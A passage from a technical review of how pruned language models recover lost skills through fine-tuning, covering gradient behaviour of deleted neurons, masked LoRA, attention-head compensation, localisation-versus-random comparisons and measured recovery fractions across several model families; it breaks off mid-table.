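Forcing a reasoning model to answer slightly changes the form of its output. Larger changes could help settle the question Pochinkov and Schoots left open about code. A researcher could compare the probabilities the pruned model assigns to two short programs, ask it in plain English what a program will print, or give it the first few lines of a solution to continue. If it does well on these tasks but badly when writing code from scratch, pruning has probably damaged its ability to write code more than its knowledge of code.

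These comparisons need baselines because changing the form of a test usually changes its difficulty. Guessing between two programs gives 50% accuracy, and recognising a correct program is easier than writing one. Researchers should run every version of the test on both the unpruned model and a randomly pruned control. They can then check whether targeted pruning, compared with those two baselines, lowers the score on one version much more than on the others.

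A similar comparison can separate remembering a fact from using it. The experimenter asks a question that requires a fact from memory, then asks it again with the fact included in the prompt. If the model fails only the first version, it has lost access to the fact but can still reason with it. If it fails both, the problem lies in reading the prompt, reasoning or answering. Nguyen and colleagues cite Zhang and others' comparison of compression methods, which suggests that compression affects memorisation and reasoning differently. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Salim and colleagues ran this paired test, so their results can't show how quickly the two abilities decline relative to each other.

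A model that passes any of these tests has kept at least part of the skill. Failing all of them is weaker evidence that the skill is gone, since the experimenter may not have found the form of question that works. Fine-tuning searches much more widely than a person trying prompts, but it also changes the weights, so a model that passes afterwards may have learned the skill from the new examples.

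## Which weights fine-tuning can change after pruning

Whether fine-tuning can bring back a deleted weight depends on how the experimenter deleted it. Some deleted weights change at the first training step, some stay at zero throughout training, and some no longer exist. The gradient shows which of these will happen and when the surviving weights have to recover the skill instead.

### Gradients through a deleted neuron

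Take neuron $i$ in a plain feed-forward layer. Let $z_i = w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x + b_i$ be its value before the nonlinear function, $a_i = \sigma(z_i)$ its activation, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one token, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w^{\text{out}}_i} = a_i\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w^{\text{in}}_i} = (w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot g)\,\sigma'(z_i)\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = (w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot g)\,\sigma'(z_i)$$

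If pruning sets a single output weight to zero, the weight's gradient is still the neuron's activation times one entry of $g$, which can be nonzero. The first token that activates the neuron will therefore usually move the weight away from zero. The same is true of a single pruned input weight if the neuron's output weights survive. Keeping these weights at zero requires a mask. According to *PERP* (Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues, 2023), the software usually still includes the pruned weights when it computes gradients, but forces them back to zero.

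Pochinkov and Schoots set a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights all to zero, so $z_i = 0$ on every input. ReLU outputs zero there, and so does GELU, the smooth alternative used in three of the four language-model families they pruned. The output weights get no gradient because the activation is zero, and the input weights and bias get none because the output weights are zero. A freshly started optimiser therefore never changes any of them, and the neuron stays dead for as long as training lasts. Any recovery has to come from the rest of the network.

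Whether a deleted neuron can recover depends on exactly how the experimenter deleted it. If the experimenter forgets to zero a positive bias, the neuron has the same positive activation on every token, so its output weights get a gradient and the neuron recovers. If the experimenter zeroes the input weights and bias but leaves the output weights, recovery depends on the slope of the activation function at zero. The neuron can recover with GELU, whose slope there is 0.5, but not with ReLU, for which training software conventionally uses a slope of 0.

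A gated neuron's contribution is the product of its gate value, input value and output column. The gradient for each depends on the other two, so a neuron can recover from losing one of them but not two.

| What the experimenter zeroed | ReLU | GELU | Gated (SwiGLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | Can return | Can return | Can return |
| All input weights and biases | Stuck | Can return | Stuck |
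| Everything | Stuck | Stuck | Stuck |
| Everything, then LoRA on all feed-forward matrices | Stuck | Can return | Stuck |

Physically removing a neuron deletes its rows and columns from the weight matrices, so fine-tuning cannot update them. An experimenter could widen the layer again, but the new neuron would need new starting values.

### What LoRA changes

The last row of the table follows from how LoRA shares parameters. LoRA adds $BA$ to the output matrix, so each neuron's column changes by $B$ times that neuron's own column of $A$. All the neurons share $B$, which starts at zero. Gradients from the surviving neurons change $B$ at the first step, and from then on the deleted neuron has non-zero output weights even though it has received no gradient of its own.

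The deleted neuron's row in the input matrix is its row of $B$ times the shared $A$. That row of $B$ can change only if it gets a gradient, which is proportional to $\sigma'(0)$. With GELU, the gradient exists from the second step, so the neuron starts to respond to inputs again. It differs from the original neuron because its new weights are built from random numbers in $A$. With ReLU, the gradient is zero and the neuron stays dead. The neuron also stays dead in a gated layer, because its gate row and input row are both zero and each makes the other's gradient zero. If the experimenter applies LoRA only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues originally did, deleted feed-forward neurons stay dead in all three designs.

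LoRA has a more general problem with scattered zeros. $BA$ is dense, so adding it into a pruned matrix fills the zeros in. Zimmer and colleagues solve this with masked LoRA:

$$W = W_0 + M \odot BA$$

The mask $M$ has a zero wherever pruning deleted a weight. Masked LoRA applies it to the update $BA$ throughout training. In OPT-13B with half its weights removed, this gave an average accuracy of 49.65% on a set of standard tests, compared with 50.88% for ordinary LoRA. Training with ordinary LoRA and masking $BA$ only at the end gave 47.40%, because the model had come to rely on values that the mask then deleted.

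The mask also determines which weights could have produced a recovery. Any gain from masked LoRA must come from surviving weights, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on reasoning models, but ordinary LoRA can also refill pruned weights, which may account for part of its gain.

### A repair with two neurons

A small network illustrates how surviving neurons take over for pruned ones. It has two ReLU neurons, no biases and one output $y$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, the step size is 0.5, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target $t = 1$.

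Suppose pruning zeroed neuron 1's output weight and left its input weights at (1, 0). We leave neuron 2 out for now. Neuron 1's activation is 1 and the output is 0, so the gradient for the output weight is $(0 - 1) \times 1 = -1$. One step takes the weight to 0.5. The error is now −0.5, and the next step takes the output weight to 0.75 and raises the first input weight to 1.125. The neuron is quickly regaining its old role because its input weights still make it respond to the right input.

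Suppose pruning removes neuron 1. Neuron 2 has input weights (0.2, 1) and output weight 1. It is mainly used for another skill, which requires an output of 1 on the input (0, 1). On (1, 0) it produces only 0.2, so the error is −0.8. The gradient is $-0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.16$ for the output weight and $-0.8 \times 1 = -0.8$ for the first input weight. The second input weight has zero gradient because its input is zero.

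| | After pruning | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2's input weights | (0.2, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0.79, 1) |
| Neuron 2's output weight | 1 | 1.08 | 1.186 |
| Output on (1, 0), the lost skill | 0.2 | 0.648 | 0.937 |
| Output on (0, 1), the other skill | 1 | 1.08 | 1.186 |

The lost skill is nearly back after two steps, but the other skill's output is now 19% too high. Both skills use the same output weight, and the training data contains no examples of the other skill that would correct this error.

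Freezing the output weight avoids the damage. Training only the first input weight raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.8, so the output on (1, 0) rises to 0.8 while the output on (0, 1) stays at exactly 1. The second output doesn't change because the two inputs don't overlap. If the other skill used the input (0.5, 1), the same training would raise its output from 1.1 to 1.4. Real inputs overlap a great deal, so protecting other skills usually requires including examples of them in the training data.

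The weight that made the cleanest repair in this example had no part in the mechanism that pruning removed.

### Choosing what to train

Zimmer and colleagues compared which parameters to train after pruning OPT-2.7B. They set the smallest weights to zero, then in each run trained one group of parameters for 1,000 steps on general web text. One group, the normalisation parameters, rescales and shifts each token's vector as it passes between parts of the network.

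| Parameters trained | Share of model | Accuracy at 50% sparsity | Perplexity at 50% | Accuracy at 70% | Perplexity at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40.01% | 265 | 32.38% | 7,252 |
| Normalisation | 0.013% | 44.72% | 17.2 | 38.32% | 58.1 |
| Biases | 0.034% | 45.29% | 16.6 | 39.49% | 37.2 |
| Masked LoRA | 0.882% | 45.92% | 15.8 | 41.56% | 25.6 |
| All surviving weights | 100% | 45.44% | 15.6 | 42.44% | 26.9 |

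The unpruned model scored 47.81%, with a perplexity of 12.5. At 50% sparsity, training only the biases recovered 68% of the lost accuracy, compared with 70% for training all parameters. Biases are too few to store a language model's knowledge, and they work by shifting the thresholds and averages of existing neurons, so most of what the model needed for the tests must have survived in the other weights. At 70% sparsity, training the biases recovered only 46%, compared with 65% for full training, which suggests that heavier pruning had destroyed connections that these shifts couldn't replace. Training only the embeddings or the final output layer barely helped at any sparsity level.

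These tests measure the general performance of a model pruned for compression. Selective pruning aims to remove the weights one skill needs most, so tuning the biases may recover less of that skill.

Another option is to train the layers separately, so that each one reproduces the output of the original layer. For a weight matrix $W$ with inputs $X$, the objective is

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert WX - (M \odot \hat W)X \rVert^2$$

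Zimmer and colleagues used local reconstruction with only 128 text samples to raise a half-pruned OPT-30B from 36.39% to 51.81%, against 55.07% before pruning. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that this method matches and sometimes beats full fine-tuning. It also reports that the amount of the model reconstructed at once hardly matters, except that working on one matrix at a time is consistently worse. Local reconstruction is a very attractive way to repair a model, but its success is weak evidence that a skill survived pruning, because the original model provides the correct output for every layer.

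An experimenter can also train the weights with the highest Fisher scores, meaning the largest mean squared gradients on the target skill. However, the gradient formulas show that a fully deleted neuron has no gradient, so its Fisher score is zero and a mask computed after pruning can never select it. A mask computed before pruning may select mostly dead weights. The earlier experiments with super weights also suggest that highly sensitive weights may be poor ones to train. Zimmer and colleagues didn't include Fisher-selected weights in their comparison, so how well training these weights would repair a pruned model is an open question.

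Random sets of weights, the usual control, do surprisingly well. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that training randomly chosen weights in intact models matched standard methods. In OPT-13B, training 0.001% of the weights came within two percentage points of training 0.1%. But the smallest sets needed learning rates as high as 0.1, which would normally make training unstable. Comparing a located set with a random one at a single learning rate may therefore reflect which set that rate suits.

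### RestoreLCC: repairing selected attention heads

*Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents the most targeted method, RestoreLCC, which leaves the pruned weights unchanged and adds a learned vector to the output of chosen attention heads.

To measure what each head lost, the method first runs the same text through the original and pruned models, subtracts the head's output in one from its output in the other, and collects the differences over many examples. A singular value decomposition breaks these differences into perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by how much of the difference lies along each.

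The researchers choose the heads by probing. They pair each question with its correct answer and a wrong one, which is the most similar answer from the other questions. For every head, they add the main lost direction back to the pruned model's output on the question. They then train a small linear classifier to tell whether this repaired output belongs with the original model's output on the question plus the correct answer or on the question plus the wrong one. They rank heads by the classifier's accuracy and keep the top 10 to 25%.

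The compensation step trains a vector for each chosen head:

$$c = \sum_i \beta_i v_i + b$$

The directions stay fixed, and training on instruction data sets the strengths $\beta_i$ and the extra vector $b$. The result is the same for every input, so users can store it as a bias and the model runs as fast as before. For the same reason, compensation can't rebuild a computation that depends on the input. It can only shift a head's output so that the surviving computations work better, much like the biases Zimmer and colleagues trained.

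Average accuracy on seven tests in LLaMA-7B, which scored 59.99% before pruning, was as follows:

| Pruning method | Pruned | LoRA | RestoreLCC | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% of weights | 54.09% | 56.27% | 58.83% | 58.43% |
| SparseGPT, two in every four weights | 48.99% | 51.66% | 55.00% | 56.44% |
| SlimGPT, 20% in whole units | 57.54% | 58.45% | 59.76% | – |

RestoreLCC beat LoRA each time, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. It beat full fine-tuning once, by 0.4 points, and trailed it once, by 1.4. Feng and colleagues give no error bars, so the 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that RestoreLCC works better than full fine-tuning. RestoreLCC also used the original model's activations, which ordinary fine-tuning does not.

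Choosing heads by probing accounts for 1.26 of the 4.74 points RestoreLCC gained on the Wanda-pruned model. With randomly chosen heads, the model still gained 3.48 points and reached 57.57%, which is better than LoRA. Choosing the heads whose outputs pruning had changed least gave 58.14%, so the most useful heads to intervene on weren't simply the most damaged ones.

The case for using lost directions is less convincing. A head in this model outputs 128 numbers, and Feng and colleagues use all 128 directions, which together can form any vector of that size. The directions and the extra vector $b$ can therefore represent the same changes. Yet accuracy fell to 57.13% without the directions and to 58.26% without $b$. These differences must come from how the optimiser behaves under the two parameterisations, or from chance.

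Some of the recovery was new learning. When Feng and colleagues trained on 100 examples of one task, a model with 60% of its weights removed scored 70.40% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 66.79% before pruning. For a yes-or-no reading test, they translated some of the learned vectors into words, and "yes" and "no" were among the top results, so training had apparently taught the model which kind of answer to give.

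### Does it help to train where the skill was?

Even when a careful deletion test supports the claim that a skill depended on particular parameters, it doesn't follow that pruning damaged those parameters or that training them will restore the skill best. The intuitive case for targeted repair relies on all three claims.

Pruning may leave the parameters untrainable. If the experimenter deleted the located neurons completely, ordinary fine-tuning can't change them, so training at that location means training neighbouring neurons. If the experimenter zeroed only their output weights, the input weights still hold part of the old mechanism, so fine-tuning doesn't have to rebuild it from scratch.

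The argument also assumes that the best place to make a change to restore a skill is the place where damage breaks it. A change elsewhere in the network could restore the skill by another route. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

They located 652 facts by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer completed it correctly. Then they restored the clean internal values in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Next they edited each fact at different layers, mostly with ROME, which changes one feed-forward output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If a fact's location shows where to edit it, edits should work best in the layers where tracing found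 the fact.

The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

That test could show little benefit, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. They repeated it with other methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five, and with other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. Layer choice now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving far more unexplained than before, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

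Strengthening a known fact is the closest of these goals to repairing a skill, but the models had not been pruned, and short factual sentences are much simpler than arithmetic or coding. Causal tracing also finds where information passes through the network, and the weights that produce that information may be elsewhere. The study provides strong evidence against using tracing to choose a layer, but less evidence about other ways of locating a skill or about choosing individual neurons.

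### Located against random parameters at equal budgets

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose in advance where the knowledge would be stored, so their test did not depend on a method for locating it. They first trained a model on most of a set of questions about invented authors. They then taught it the remaining questions by changing only a random 10% of the feed-forward output columns. Finally, they tried to make it forget those remaining questions by changing either the same columns or an equally large random set from elsewhere.

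Updating the true columns had no detectable advantage over updating the others. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining, no p-value fell below 0.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one method scored 0.593 with the true columns and 0.586 with the others. Five runs per condition could miss a small benefit, but not the large one we would expect if the argument for targeting were correct. Lee and colleagues also trained each set of columns to imitate a model that had never learned the questions, and the others did about as well as the true columns.

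In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They confined the personal details of invented people to preselected weights, then compared ordinary unlearning methods with one that targeted those weights. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and checked whether the unlearned ones came back. The targeted method leaked least for email addresses, but the best ordinary method did equally well for phone and licence numbers. The methods also used different training objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of location. Still, location may matter more for removing information thoroughly than for changing the model's answers.

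The size of the set may matter too. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared located modules with random sets of the same size when removing hazardous knowledge. The located modules were generally much more effective when the sets were small or medium-sized, but the gap often narrowed as the sets grew, because a large random set is likely to include some relevant modules. Such overlap can't explain the null result of Lee and colleagues, who drew their random columns from outside the true region. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), which also matched the number of parameters across located and random components, focuses on which components a method locates. Methods that trace effects on the output may miss the layers that look up a fact, leaving the fact open to extraction in other ways.

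All four studies concern removal, and adding an ability could work differently. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) fine-tuned neurons linked to a particular language and found no improvement on a reasoning test. Fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. But the model had already adapted to the task through its attention layers, so there may have been little left to gain.

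The comparison with random heads by Feng and colleagues comes closest to a test on pruned models. It favours the located heads by 1.26 points, reported without error bars. However, the study aimed to improve general performance after compression, and it searched for heads that would be good places to repair rather than for where a skill used to be.

A direct test would remove one skill by selective pruning while leaving the deleted neurons trainable. It would then train those neurons in one copy of the model and an equal number of random neurons from the same layers in another, with several random draws and a separately tuned learning rate for each set. A third copy, trained with the deleted neurons frozen, would show how much of the skill the remaining neurons can recover on their own. Scores on other skills would show whether training the deleted neurons does less harm to those skills,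 even if it doesn't restore the lost one faster.

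## How much of a pruned skill comes back, and where

Researchers report recovery in different ways, so comparing their results requires a common measure. The recovered fraction is the share of the score lost to pruning that later training wins back:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score after pruning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after pruning}}$$

If pruning lowers a model's score from 80% to 20% and training raises it to 50%, the model has recovered half of what it lost. This fraction goes above 100% when training takes the model past its original score, and below zero when training makes the pruned model worse. The fraction means little when pruning barely lowered the score, because one or two test questions can then account for much of the drop.

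### Pruning the neurons for place names

Lo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model can recover a concept after losing the neurons most closely tied to it. They fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs to label four kinds of name, zeroed the half of its neurons ranked highest for place names by the probeless method, and retrained the model for up to eight epochs. They did the same with DistilGPT2, a small text-generating model, and also tried pruning a random half of its neurons.

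The results are F1 scores across all four kinds of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the proportion of the model's labels that are right with the proportion of the names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Pruned | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
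| Retrained, 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Retrained, 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| Retrained, 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT regained 98% of its lost performance in two epochs of fine-tuning and 99% in eight. Its F1 on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941 after two epochs. Pruning the neurons most closely tied to people's names caused an almost identical drop and recovery. The speed of recovery is less striking given that the model originally learned the whole task in three epochs.

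DistilGPT2 with its place-name neurons pruned had a recovered fraction of 249% after eight epochs of retraining. The original model was poor at the task and evidently had more to learn, so an unpruned copy would probably also have improved with eight more epochs. Lo and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the original, so it is impossible to separate repair from ordinary further training.

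### Random pruning did more damage

In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons lowered F1 by 0.049, while pruning random neurons lowered it by 0.224, more than four times as much. If the model had relied especially on the place-name neurons, pruning them should have lowered F1 more than pruning random ones. Lo and colleagues write that they expected random pruning to do more harm, because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts that the task needs. But removing neurons that matter less to a task should do less harm.

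The difference may arise because the two kinds of pruning damaged different layers. At most 1% of the place-name neurons were in layer 0, whereas random pruning would take about a seventh of its neurons from there, and damage to layer 0 affects every later layer. A random control that removed as many neurons from each layer as the place-name pruning did would test this.

Lo and colleagues report no random control for DistilBERT, so its collapse may have come from losing half its neurons, regardless of which ones. The collapse also extended beyond place names. The pruned model found only 15% of all names, but place names make up about 30% of the names in the data, so a model that had lost only those could still have found most of the others.

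The ranking picked out neurons that respond to place names, but the experiment doesn't show that the model depended on them more than on any other half of the network. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a concept moved from one place to another, and much better evidence that half of a small network can relearn a labelling task from the original training data.

### Which neurons took over

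To follow the concept of place names through retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked neurons by how distinctively they respond to place names and converted each rank to a saliency score from 0 to 1, with the top 100 neurons scoring 1. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons scoring above 0.5 fell from 22% to 9% after pruning and retraining, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. They conclude that the concept had moved to earlier layers.

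Some of this shift could come from measuring saliency as a rank, since a surviving neuron can move up just because pruning removed the neurons above it. The most salient individual neurons were still in the last layers after retraining, which suggests that the concept spread out more than it moved.

The other models don't clearly support the claim. In GPT-2, the last layer's share of salient neurons rose from 1% to 11%. For DistilGPT2, the published figures conflict. The last layer's share in the unpruned model is 26% in one set of results and 7% in another. Depending on which is right, the share either fell sharply or hardly changed after the place-name pruning.

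Lo and colleagues also suggest that the neurons that took over were "primed" because they already responded to something similar. For each neuron, they collected the five words that activated it most before pruning and after retraining. They converted the words to vectors that represent meaning, averaged each set, and measured the similarity of the two averages. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The new words were all related to places, mostly nationalities, while "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were also in the original five.

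In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining tended to have high similarity too, but Lo and colleagues caution that the scores vary widely and that the exact relationship is unclear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had high similarity whether or not they were salient. The layer averages from the experiment on people's names suggest the opposite relationship, since the last two layers had the highest saliency after retraining (0.80 and 0.87) and the lowest similarity (0.11 and 0.04). The idea of primed neurons is plausible, since a surviving neuron that already responds to the right inputs has less to learn, but these measurements don't establish it.

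It is also uncertain whether only surviving neurons took part in the recovery. Lo and colleagues set the pruned weights to zero but don't mention a mask that would have kept them at zero during retraining. Their map of the network that was retrained after losing people's names does label the pruned neurons as inactive, which suggests that most of them stayed inactive.

### Mathematics and code models

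Siam and colleagues studied recovery in larger models and with harder skills, using four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, each specialised for either mathematics or code. They removed between 5% and 35% of the feed-forward neurons in every layer, starting with those least specific to the model's domain. They then trained the models with LoRA for two epochs on about 7,500 school-level word problems or 7,000 coding examples. Because the pruned neurons had been removed entirely, any recovery had to come from the rest of the network.

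These are the results at 35% pruning:

| Model | Original | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Relative gain | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B mathematics | 94.47% | 57.85% | 73.84% | 28% | 44% |
| 1.5B mathematics | 84.00% | 22.37% | 51.25% | 129% | 47% |
| 7B code | 85.37% | 43.29% | 68.29% | 58% | 59% |
| 1.5B code | 62.80% | 6.71% | 31.10% | 363% | 43% |

Siam and colleagues report the relative gain, which divides the improvement by the score after pruning. The 1.5B code model had by far the largest relative gain, 363%, but only because its score after pruning was very low. It regained 24.4 points, nearly the same as the 7B code model's 25.0, and recovered 43% of its loss, the lowest fraction of the four models.

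For mathematics, model size seems to have mattered more for withstanding pruning than for recovering from it. Right after pruning, the 7B mathematics model had lost 39% of its original score and the 1.5B model 73%, but fine-tuning recovered a similar share of the loss in both. For code, the larger model did better both after pruning and after fine-tuning.

Heavier pruning lowered the mathematics models' final scores, but fine-tuning generally recovered a larger fraction of the lost performance. In the 7B mathematics model, it recovered 17% of the lost performance at 10% pruning, 29% at 20% and 44% at 35%. This may be because light pruning mostly removes what brief fine-tuning can't replace, while heavier pruning adds much damage that is easy to repair. In the 7B code model, the recovered fraction peaked at 78% with 15% pruning, then fell to 59% with heavier pruning.

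These figures come from single runs, and small differences among them are probably noise. The coding test has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points. After fine-tuning, the 1.5B code model scored higher with 10% or 15% of its neurons removed than with 5%, but only by three or four problems. The 7B mathematics model lost 1.22 points at 5% pruning and another 0.15 in fine-tuning. That gives a recovered fraction of −12%, but the 0.15-point drop is only about two questions. Comparing mathematics with code is also unfair, because the code models trained with ten times the learning rate and twice the LoRA rank.

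Part of the loss came from models failing to stop writing, as also happened in the reasoning models that Nguyen and colleagues pruned. At 35% pruning, the 7B mathematics model fell into endless repetition in 99.6% of its responses, though many of those responses still counted as correct because the answer came before the repetition. Fine-tuning cut the rate to 18%. In the 1.5B code model, fine-tuning cut the rate from 92% to 1.5%, but the model regained less than half of the score it had lost on writing working code.

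### After the most selective neurons are gone

All of those recoveries followed the removal of the neurons that seemed least useful for the skill. Siam and colleagues also tried removing the neurons most specific to it. Performance nearly failed when 5% of neurons were removed and collapsed completely at about 10%. Answers to general questions and everyday conversation changed relatively little, so the damage was at least partly specific to the skill. These results are stronger evidence for localisation than DistilBERT's collapse, because the models kept most of their scores when they lost the 10% of neurons least specific to the skill.

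Random pruning also harmed the target skill more than removing the least selective neurons did, but Siam and colleagues don't directly compare random pruning with removing the most selective neurons.

They also don't report any fine-tuning after this reverse pruning, so the best test of whether a located skill can be recovered is missing. That test would be to remove the 10% of neurons that seem most important for mathematics, retrain the model, and compare it with one that lost a random 10%.

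### Pruning share and amount of data

Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, measured recovery over a wider range of pruning in models that answer questions about images. They pruned the language part of each model, removing whole layers at the 15% and 30% pruning levels, and attention heads and neurons within layers at 45% and 60%. They then retrained the model on its original instruction data while also training its internal vectors to match those of the unpruned model. The scores are averages over nine tests.

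| Share pruned | LLaVA (7B): pruned, then retrained | Recovered | Bunny (3B): pruned, then retrained | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 38.78, then 52.68 | 93% | 46.10, then 51.36 | 91% |
| 30% | 37.15, then 51.75 | 88% | 35.82, then 48.97 | 82% |
| 45% | 17.42, then 45.10 | 76% | 24.61, then 46.95 | 82% |
| 60% | 3.62, then 41.96 | 77% | 7.53, then 43.51 | 81% |

The original scores were 53.70 for LLaVA and 51.89 for Bunny. (A third model, InternVL, has retrained scores that are almost exactly the same percentage of the original on every test, which would be very unlikely in real measurements.)

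Recovery averaged 77% of the lost performance after 60% of the language model was deleted, but it varied widely between tests. On a yes-or-no test about objects in pictures, LLaVA fell from 87.0 to 3.9 and returned to 84.1, recovering 96% of the loss. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50, so relearning only the answer format would count as recovering 55% of the loss. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions, the same model recovered only 37%.

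With up to 45% pruning, training on 5% of the data (about 33,000 examples for LLaVA) achieved more than 90% of the performance reached with the full data. At 60% pruning, the gap between partial and full data widened. At 15% pruning, training only the small component that converts image features into the language model's input kept all three models above 95% of their original performance, so most of what they needed must have survived in the pruned language model.

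Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, tried to predict how much training a pruned model needs. They pruned language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, retrained them on up to a billion tokens of general text, and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L = L_0 + \left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{N_0}\right)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N_C}{N_0^{\alpha}} + \frac{D_C}{D^{\beta}} + E\right)$$

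Here $L_0$ is the loss before pruning, $\rho$ the share pruned, $N_0$ the original number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. Only the data term, $D_C/D^{\beta}$, depends on the amount of training, and the other terms set the level at which the loss flattens out. If $\beta$ were 0.5, each doubling of the data would shrink the data term by 29%, so each doubling would help less than the one before. The loss of smaller models fell faster during retraining. But the formula predicts average loss on general text, and a model can come close to its old loss while still being bad at arithmetic.

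Earlier methods used very different amounts of data. According to Chen and colleagues, LLM-Pruner retrained on 50,000 instruction examples, while Shortened Llama used 627 billion tokens of pre-training text. Sheared LLaMA also relied on continued pre-training, and Siam and colleagues chose LoRA to avoid that expense. *PASER* (2025) instead selects retraining examples according to which abilities pruning damaged most.

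### Pruning in small steps

An experimenter can alternate between pruning and retraining instead of making all the cuts first. In *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed a few neurons or layers that seemed redundant for mathematics, trained the model on worked solutions, and repeated the cycle until about 40% of the parameters were gone. As a control, they removed the parameters in one step and trained the model on the same data for about the same time.

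| Model, tested on school-level word problems | Original | Pruned in one step, then trained | Pruned gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 54.7% | 44.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 70.0% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (reinforcement learning) | 85.7% | 0% | 84.9% |

Cutting 5% at a time gave an average accuracy 9% higher than cutting 10% at a time, and 14% higher than cutting 20%. Smaller steps probably work better because the model still works after each cut, so training only has to repair minor damage. Small steps matter most for reinforcement learning, because a model that produces only nonsense earns no reward for correct answers and has almost nothing to learn from. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the Qwen models pruned in one step often produced incoherent output and never recovered.

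Gemma's score rose from 70.0% to 77.6% during the first few rounds, before the heavier losses set in, because the training was teaching the model new mathematics as well as repairing it. The final model scored about seven points below that peak, so its return to roughly the starting score does not show full recovery. Zhao and colleagues give no scores between each cut and the training that followed, which makes it impossible to calculate how much of the lost skill came back.

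### Losses that remained after retraining

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that large losses remained even under conditions very favourable to recovery. They removed whole layers, then trained all the remaining weights on the unpruned model's own solutions to school-level word problems, the same kind of problem as in the test. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning and recovered to 51.5% at best, regaining 65% of its loss. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%, regaining 72% of its loss. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3% after retraining, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

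To check that the lost accuracy wasn't just due to trouble writing long answers, researchers tested three models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which need no extended reasoning and only a single-digit answer. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%. Fine-tuning on general instructions raised it to 51.1%, recovering about half of the loss.

Much longer training may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed, which was then trained on about 94 billion tokens with the original model as its teacher. After some further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on the word problems, roughly half of the original model's score, and still did poorly on simple sums. Minitron's developers report better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, so this result applies to one training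 recipe and doesn't establish a general limit on recovery.

Deleting layers also shortens the sequence of computations a model can carry out, which might explain why these losses persist. But in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) found that pruning can do lasting damage even when no layers are removed. They zeroed the smallest weights in RoBERTa and then fine-tuned it on various tasks. Removing some of these weights barely affected performance on easier tasks, but the same pruning did more damage when the task was harder or had fewer training examples.

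They then compared four ways of treating the small weights during fine-tuning:

| Small weights at the start | During fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Original values | Free to change |
| Original values | Frozen |
| Zero | Frozen |
| Zero | Free to change |

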